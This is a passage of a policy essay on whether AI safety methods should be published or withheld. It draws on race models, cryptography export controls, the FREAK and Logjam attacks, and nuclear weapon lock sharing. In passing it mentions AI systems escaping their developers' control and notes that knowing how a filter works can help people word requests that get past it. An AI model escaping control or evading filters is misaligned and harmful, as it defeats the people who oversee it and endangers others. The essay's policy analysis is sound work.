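Competition gives a developer another reason to trade a safety gain for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all teams.

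If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity leads both teams to choose full safety, which removes the danger.

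Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include better safety methods, but they are easy to add. In the model, a team that takes full precautions loses a whole point from its score. If a published method halves that loss, the effect on the race is the same as doubling *μ*, because skill then counts for twice as much relative to safety. A higher *μ* lowers the risk in every version of the model, because teams gain less by skipping precautions. For the two teams above, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If the teams know each other's skill, it falls from 67% to 42%.

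Some safety methods make a dangerous system less dangerous, which also makes it more tempting to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this as a race between two states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states. Both states gradually learn more, and a state that masters the technology can use it safely. Enmity here means how bad losing would be, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be.

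The paper's example settings show the effect for two evenly matched states. Each use of the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the powerful version's chance is 22% and enmity is 0.3, both states stick to the weaker version, and the race has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster. If a researcher then publishes a method that cuts the powerful version's risk to 16%, both states switch to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. The method would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make disaster less likely than before.

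If enmity is 0.6, the same method helps. Losing is now so bad that both states use the powerful version even at 22%, and publication lowers the chance of disaster from about 23% to about 17%. Both states are already taking the biggest risks, so the method can't make them less cautious. Stafford and colleagues therefore conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, though high enmity never makes the race itself safer. But a bitter enemy is also the rival whose gain in capability would worry the home country most.

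They conclude that weapons researchers sometimes do better to wait until a safety method is good enough to reduce the danger substantially before sharing it. They also conclude that researchers may do more good by making a less powerful version of a weapon safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one.

Trager and Dafoe reached a milder conclusion in related work with Stafford, Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which companies trade safety against performance. Competition can erase the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but according to the post, a breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase the total risk in practice, because that requires two quite restrictive assumptions. The conclusions may differ partly because states in the race model choose among only a few versions, so a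 small improvement in safety can cause a large jump in risk.

The companies' starting point matters in this model too. Some may already be so close to the limit of what they can build that more performance is prohibitively expensive. In that case, a safety improvement always reduces the risk, unless it also helps researchers raise that limit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much of a safety gain competitors would give back by moving faster. It models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from another group's scenario. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower that chance to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace. In the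 model they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements tested, they give back between 26% and 34% of the gain. If a rival country gave back 30%, the $10 billion saving in the earlier example would shrink to $7 billion, which still leaves a good case for publishing.

Faster safety research may even make competitors more patient. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that are in danger only when their capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race when the threshold rises slowly but hold back when it rises fast enough, presumably because the wait is short. However, a lower risk of disaster pushes them back towards racing. A method that helps safety catch up sooner could therefore have the opposite effect to one that only makes running ahead less dangerous.

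The models also differ on whether competitors should know how far along the others are. This matters because a safety paper can reveal what its authors' systems can do. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when nobody knows. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back, since a firm can't respond to an advance it hasn't seen.

### What AI developers actually do

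None of these models uses data on how real developers respond to a new safety method. The usual real-world example is human feedback training. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this training may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but human feedback also made the models much more useful, so the laboratories had a commercial reason to release them anyway.

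Developers can respond this way only if they are holding back to begin with. One commenter on the post doubted that they were and thought they might never hold back, in which case safety work is simply good. The author agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint at the time, but thought this could easily change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. A laboratory that delays a model because it fails a safety test is holding back, and a method that gets the model through the test will bring the release forward.

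Taking more risk because a system is safer isn't always bad. CNAS predicts this kind of risk compensation when it argues that armed forces will give AI systems more access as the systems become more trustworthy, and it counts the wider access as a benefit. Similarly, someone who buys better brakes may reasonably drive a little faster. But an AI developer decides how much risk to take, while other people bear much of the danger.

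A method that developers overrate is worse. Suppose the developer in the small model believes that a new lie detector has doubled *θ*, but the detector doesn't work. The developer raises its speed to 0.4 as before, and the probability of disaster rises from 2% to 8%. Publishing tests that expose weak methods would help prevent this, and a rival's laboratory needs those results as much as anyone.

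There is a little experimental evidence on racing in general. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. That fits a result in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a state that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. The experiment doesn't show what players would do if the unsafe option became safer. An experimenter could test this by lowering the risk of that option halfway through the game and counting how many players switch to it.

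### Rules that would keep the safety gain

The most direct remedy is a limit on speed. If a rule held the developer in the small model to its old speed of 0.2, the better method would cut the probability of disaster to 1%, as its inventors hoped. A looser limit of 0.25 would still cut it to about 1.6%.

A limit on capability research works much better when it binds every laboratory. In Gan's model, a common limit on the computing power laboratories devote to this research lengthens the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one laboratory slows down that much alone, the other two slow only a little, and the chance falls to 57%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan therefore expects it to lower the risk somewhat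 without slowing the race. A rule that covered American and Chinese laboratories would need a way to verify how each side used its chips.

Liability raises *D* by making the developer pay for more of the harm to others, so the developer gives more weight to their losses when it decides how much of the safety gain to use for going faster. If *D* rose from 5 to 10, the developer's best speed with the better method would go back to 0.2, and the probability of disaster would be 1%. The developer would still respond to the better method by going faster, because with *D* at 10 the probability would have been only 0.5% under the old method. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay out more than it owns. An American court would also struggle to collect from a Chinese military laboratory.

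Minimum safety standards can help if they cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe. Suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and better, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

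Governments could also try to help careful developers take the lead by subsidising their computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. They find that such subsidies don't reliably make the race safer unless the favoured developers care much more about safety than their competitors do.

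Gan finds that the race would also slow if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and so none would gain by rushing. Even most supporters of publishing would not accept that much openness. The finding conflicts with Bostrom's worry that open science and code would make the race closer. But it holds only if the laboratories publish everything immediately, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

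A government can instead offer knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash payments wouldn't work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the lagging state would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the lagging state close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can hold even if the states can't monitor each other perfectly, but when the prize for winning is large, the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large.

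Stafford and Trager don't model safety research, but a government could try the same bargain with a safety method. It would have to keep the method secret until the rival agreed to the terms. Meanwhile, the systems of the rival and of every other developer who might have used the method would stay as dangerous as before.

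## What restricting cryptography did

A government that holds back a safety method as a bargaining chip needs it to stay secret until the other side agrees. The American attempt to hold back cryptography, the science of keeping messages private and proving who sent them, gives some idea of how long such secrets last and the drawbacks of keeping them. From the late 1970s until 2000, US officials tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, first by restricting research and then products. Like AI safety methods, encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, including a rival.

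### The attempt to restrict research

Until the 1970s, almost all advanced American work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Their method was the first published example of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without sharing a secret beforehand.

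In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob both know the prime number 23 and the base 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends back 19. Alice then divides 19⁶ by 23, Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 8 and 19 still needs 6 or 15 to work out the key. Finding either number is easy when the prime is 23, but no one knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the prime has many hundreds of digits.

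According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but regarded their technique as classified anyway. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

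Hellman and two of his students were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal but couldn't rule out a prosecution. He advised Hellman to present the students' papers himself, because a long court case would hurt them more than him. Hellman did so while the students stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

Patent secrecy orders failed almost as quickly. In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler received an order too. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June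 and the engineers' in October.

Inman also sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research, but it had no chance in a Congress that wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade. The agency had more influence over research grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing results from two projects proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. The Foundation funded both. It required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision, and it agreed on different wording with Rivest's university, MIT.

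By then the NSA had missed its best opportunity. It had approved an earlier grant to Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA, a public-key method that he, Adleman and Adi Shamir announced in 1977. According to an internal history, Rivest's proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. When the three offered a technical report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, they received 7,000 requests.

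That left voluntary prepublication review. In 1981 a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel proposed that researchers send papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the system would become compulsory. By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both objections with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman recalled that the system lasted a decade and then broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

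The wider question of what to do about university research went to a panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology but very little of it through universities or open publication. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It would allow restrictions on university research only if a technology met four conditions:

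- It is developing quickly, and the step from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel thought that the kind of review used in cryptography was unlikely to suit other fields. It was more concerned about the know-how that foreign visitors could gain by working on American projects for a long time.

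President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which still limits what American agencies can demand of the researchers they fund. Under the directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control it must classify it. The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export law. Critics at the time called this a loophole, including in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described the policy as still current in March 2026, but saw signs that the government might narrow the protection for sensitive projects or partners.

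### Weak encryption for foreigners

Officials had more success restricting products, because a company that wants to sell software abroad can't ignore export law as easily as a professor can. From 1992, American companies could get quick approval for exports with keys of up to 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion. The American edition of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, which give an attacker about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many keys to try.

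A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which was too few to be secure even in the 1990s. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a message encrypted by Netscape's export edition in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit message in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Intelligence agencies could presumably do this much faster than students with borrowed machines.

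Meanwhile, people abroad were getting strong encryption for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The controls covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers scanned more than 6,000 printed pages in Europe and legally rebuilt a later version of the program from them.

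Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence to publish source code, and neither settled the question. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling by two votes to one. But the court then decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

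Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to put encryption programs on his course website and lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court didn't strike down the export controls. It accepted that national security could outweigh a programmer's right to publish, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new, looser rules. The opinion is still in force in the four states the court covers, though it is narrower than people often suggest. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the issue.

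The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. People could post source code online as long as they told the government where it was.

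Lost sales probably did more to change the policy than the lawsuits. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. An American company that obeyed the 40-bit limit was therefore offering foreign customers weaker encryption than they could buy at home.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

Websites added weak encryption modes in the 1990s so that people with export browsers could connect to them. After 2000 almost nobody needed these modes, but many companies never switched them off. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed how an attacker could use them against people with modern browsers.

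The FREAK attack, published in March, exploited the export limit on RSA. RSA is secure only if an attacker can't factor a certain large number, and the export rules had capped that number at 512 bits. The attacker has to be between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a café's wireless network. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to export mode, and the website sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a weak key it didn't request, but programming errors caused several common browsers to accept it. The attacker can then read the traffic after factoring the number, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result on many visitors. Roughly a third of the websites with certificates that browsers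 trusted still accepted export keys, and the NSA's own site was vulnerable.

Logjam, published in May, did much the same to Diffie and Hellman's method. The attacker tricks the website into using a 512-bit prime, and the browser accepts it because the website's reply looks like an ordinary one. This was a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without programming errors were vulnerable. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable websites used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break each new connection that used it in about a minute. This exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

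Nobody is known to have used either attack on the public, although a careful eavesdropper would have left little trace. The companies that kept fifteen-year-old code deserve some of the blame. But the weak modes existed because American law had required them for foreigners, and by 2015 they endangered Americans as well.

### How long the secrets lasted

Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, discovered public-key cryptography before anyone outside the agency. GCHQ kept their work secret until December 1997, which accidentally created a good test of secrecy.

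| Discovery | In secret, at GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | James Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Diffie and Hellman's key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |

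The basic idea was probably rediscovered sooner than the first gap suggests. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a Berkeley undergraduate and later one of Hellman's students, worked out a less practical way for strangers to agree on a key. The shorter gaps are for working methods. Cocks found his very soon after hearing about Ellis's idea, and the MIT team found theirs within months of reading Diffie and Hellman. Knowing that such a method was possible seems to have helped both a lot.

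Three to seven years isn't a reliable average, because the table can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered or released. Some secrets lasted much longer. By 1974, designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, which breaks a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted version. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics didn't publish it until about 1990. Methods for attacking ciphers may be easier to keep secret than methods for protecting messages, because people who need protection have a reason to look for it. Most AI safety methods are more like the methods for protecting messages.

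GCHQ also gained little from its discovery. Computers in the early 1970s were slow at this kind of arithmetic, and outsiders who might have found faster versions or commercial uses didn't know about the method. It became valuable to Britain mainly after Americans published it.

### An open design that failed

Two events in 2026 showed how openness and secrecy affect trust in a protective method. The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) reports that NIST, the standards agency, had advanced it to the third round in May after 18 months of evaluation.

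HAWK disguises a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. A forger who can undo the disguise recovers the secret key. In July, Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that recovering the key was much easier than the designers had thought. The forger can exploit a hidden symmetry and then needs only to find the shortest steps between points in lattices of about half the original dimension. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

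The two researchers work for Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person directing the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, but could start from HAWK's public design and the published attempts to break it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the withdrawal was less hasty than it looks.

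Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to replace it. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A larger key would make HAWK secure again, but too inefficient to compete. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026), also by an outsider, had separately disproved a claim in the specification about what happens when an attacker registers a specially designed key.

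Open review therefore worked, though it was slow. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry, and a criminal with the same model might have found it and told no one. The review succeeded because many people had a reason to look for flaws and the design wasn't yet protecting anything valuable.

### Unexplained numbers

The second event ended an argument that had lasted since 2000. That year NIST adopted a set of equations called elliptic curves for ECDSA, a standard for digital signatures. A typical curve has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, with the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. The number *b* comes from feeding another number, the seed, into a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. The NSA supplied the seeds and didn't explain where they came from.

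The scrambling kept the NSA from simply choosing a convenient *b*. But if the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds, kept one that gave a weak curve, and presented that seed as random. Without an explanation of where the seed came from, nobody could show whether it had done this.

People had reasons to suspect the NSA of weakening cryptographic standards. In the 1970s the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the keys of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it, but declassified documents show that his denial was at best misleading. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, recounts that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA, who had a commercial interest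 in doing so, accused the agency of hiding a back door in a rival signature standard. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that the NSA did put a back door into a later standard for generating random numbers. After leaked documents drew attention to that back door in 2013, some developers moved to a curve designed by Daniel Bernstein, the former graduate student who had sued the government. Bernstein had published his reasons for choosing the curve's numbers.

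One popular story was that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Solinas died in 2023, and Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward to anyone who could find the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* announced that the seeds came from timestamps, not a phrase. According to Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026), someone had started an ordinary random-number generator from a computer's clock, and anyone can now run the same program and get the same seeds.

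This makes a back door much less plausible, because a program started from the clock gives little opportunity to search for a special seed. A few details are still unexplained, including why the NSA skipped some usable candidates. Most researchers had trusted the curves, so the mystery did limited practical harm. Still, the agency could have prevented 26 years of suspicion by publishing a short program in 2000. The seeds were always public, and keeping secret how it chose them doesn't seem to have protected anything.

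### What the restrictions achieved

The NSA had good reasons for wanting to slow the spread of cryptography, and Wallerstein lists the main ones. Foreign governments could adopt ciphers that the agency couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. Publication could also endanger American codes, since the armed forces used some machines for decades and upgraded them in small steps. Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier (1996) judged that the public-key papers of the 1970s had arguably helped foreign cryptography more than anything released since.

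Intelligence agencies gained a great deal from reading other countries' messages. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, many of them rigged, to more than 100 governments. The operation depended on customers not knowing how to check the machines, and open research reduces that kind of ignorance. The value of the messages that the agencies could read because of export controls is still secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with the harm the controls did.

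The controls probably delayed strong encryption. Through most of the 1990s, ordinary people abroad who downloaded an American browser got 40-bit keys. The NSA's influence over standards may have mattered more than the export rules, since companies hesitate to use an algorithm that isn't in a standard. But some of the delay would have happened anyway. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and companies had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, because there was almost no demand for them outside governments. Even people who tried to use strong encryption often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages.

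Inman also changed his priorities. After foreign hackers stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. Hellman had warned in 1977 that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security.

### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

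The most important difference between cryptography and AI safety favours publishing safety methods. The NSA wanted foreign governments to have weak ciphers because it could read their messages. A foreign AI system that escapes its developer's control could hurt Americans, which a broken Soviet cipher could not. In the comparison used for publishing, *a* × *d* × *H* was close to zero for Soviet ciphers, but it may be large for AI accidents. A method that makes military agents reliable is closer to the cryptographic case, because the home country might gain if a rival's agents fail.

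Outside testing is useful in both cryptography and AI safety, since neither a cipher nor a lie detector deserves much trust if only its inventors have tested it. But a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and many AI safety methods have no equivalent of a key. Someone who reads how a filter recognises dangerous requests may learn how to word one that gets through. Withholding particular test questions or detector settings can partly substitute for a key, and developers can give the people affected a few weeks' warning of a flaw, as Anthropic did with HAWK.

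Replicating a method takes more resources in AI than in cryptography. Zimmermann could write PGP alone because an encryption algorithm fits on a few pages and runs on a home computer. A laboratory that wants to repeat a new training method for large models may need thousands of chips and months of work, so such methods could stay secret longer than the difficulty of the underlying idea would suggest. Interpretability tools and tests take far fewer resources to repeat, particularly on open-weight models. AI safety also has far more researchers than cryptography had in 1982, when a few dozen people published fewer than 100 papers a year. Major AI conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. AI can also shorten the search for a method. Leiden University reports that a human reached results similar to the HAWK attack later in the same week, although knowing that an attack existed may have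 helped. A three-year secret would outlast the two-year advantage in the earlier example, but a government would be unwise to count on three years.

A government could enforce restrictions on AI more easily than on cryptography. Any competent programmer anywhere could write encryption software, which is why 805 foreign products appeared. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that the US government can cut off access to one almost overnight. If safety methods stay inside those companies, officials can restrict them without confronting academics, though Chinese laboratories could still invent their own.

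When Diffie and Hellman published, they gave foreigners the whole benefit, because the protection itself was the capability the NSA worried about. AI safety methods vary much more in how much capability they give away when published. The history of cryptography is therefore a poor guide to methods that greatly improve a model, such as human feedback training, but a useful one for tests, monitors and filters.

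Prepublication review would also be harder to run for AI safety papers. The NSA made and broke ciphers, so it could tell which papers mattered, but it still overlooked the grant that led to RSA. An agency reviewing AI safety papers would have to predict their effect on models it doesn't build. In 1982, Wallerstein already doubted that governments could judge papers in other fields as well as the NSA judged those on cryptography.

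The Corson panel's four conditions may be the most useful thing to borrow from this history. A lie detector for language models would meet the first condition, since AI moves quickly from the laboratory to products. It would probably fail the third, because it gives a rival no obvious military benefit in the near term. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, because China does a lot of safety research of its own and isn't a friendly source with secure controls. An unpublished method for making military agents follow orders might meet all four if no other country had anything like it.

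## What sharing nuclear weapon safety with rivals required

Cryptographers could often rebuild a secret method once they knew it was possible, but some methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe are much harder to pass on, even when both sides want them shared. Since the early 1960s the United States has several times had to decide whether to help another nuclear power prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. In one case a public speech was enough, but in others engineers would have had to work together for years, and their governments didn't always let them.

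### Locks, sensors and the weapons around them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. Some early American PALs were electromechanical switches that accepted a single four-digit code. They worked much like a padlock on a gun cabinet, and a country that could build a nuclear weapon could design something similar once it had the idea.

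A simple lock gives less protection against a thief who has time to take the weapon apart. Advanced permissive action links accept several codes, and some shut down after too many wrong guesses. Designers also put them deep inside the weapon, so that a thief can't just wire around them.

An environmental sensing device keeps the arming circuit disconnected until the weapon has been through the conditions of a real flight. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on American weapons, gives the example of accelerometers, which detect when a missile is in flight. A warhead that falls off a lorry does not undergo the sustained acceleration of a rocket, so its arming circuit stays disconnected.

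The handbook also shows why engineers can't just add the most advanced safety devices to a finished warhead. The parts needed to detonate it sit behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity, such as lightning. Signals can pass only through switches called stronglinks, each of which opens only for its own pattern of long and short pulses. One pattern has to come from a person, and the other often comes from the sensor that tracks the weapon's flight. The weapon also contains weaklinks, which are parts it needs to detonate. They fail early in a fire or crash, so they should disable the weapon before the heat can defeat the stronglinks. American rules allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in any credible accident.

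To design an advanced safety system, an engineer has to know which parts of the warhead matter, where they are and how much heat each can take. The choice of explosive also affects the design, because explosives that resist fire and shock are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones and don't fit every weapon. An American engineer who explained such a system properly would reveal a lot about American warheads. To adapt it to a Chinese warhead, she would have to learn about the Chinese design, which China might be even less willing to allow.

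### Four decisions about sharing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four U.S. decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and interviews with nuclear experts. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–1963 and with Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld it from China in 1990–1999 and from Pakistan in 1998–2003.

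In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that killed millions of Americans. That December, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan. Soviet engineers could read the speech and design their own locks without showing the Americans a warhead or trusting an American part. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks, but it had its own reasons for wanting control over its officers, so it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

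By the 1990s the basic idea of a PAL had been public for three decades. Chinese weapon scientists who still wanted American help presumably needed to know how to build a more advanced system. The two countries' weapon laboratories had begun to exchange visits and were the natural channel for that help. But the Clinton administration worried that explaining advanced devices would reveal too much about American warheads. It let the laboratories discuss how to guard nuclear material, but not the safety of the weapons themselves.

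Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might seize a Pakistani weapon, and they considered offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. In the end they provided only training and equipment to protect nuclear sites. One obstacle was the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Supplying locks might have counted as help. American officials also worried about giving away design information, while Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable their weapons. Few scientists in the two countries' weapon programmes knew each other well enough to settle these doubts.

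The United States and Russia signed an agreement in December 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Much of the contact went through the weapon laboratories, whose scientists already knew each other. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) writes that he first visited Russia's two main weapon laboratories in 1992, when he was director of the Los Alamos weapon laboratory. The scientists also worked together on basic physics, which he thinks made it easier to move on to more sensitive subjects.

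### Why the complex devices needed trust

Ding attributes the pattern to the complexity of the technology. A country can share a simple lock by explaining the idea, but sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so engineers have to meet, ask questions and look at each other's problems. They will do that only if they trust each other, and in his account trust comes from regular contact between scientists.

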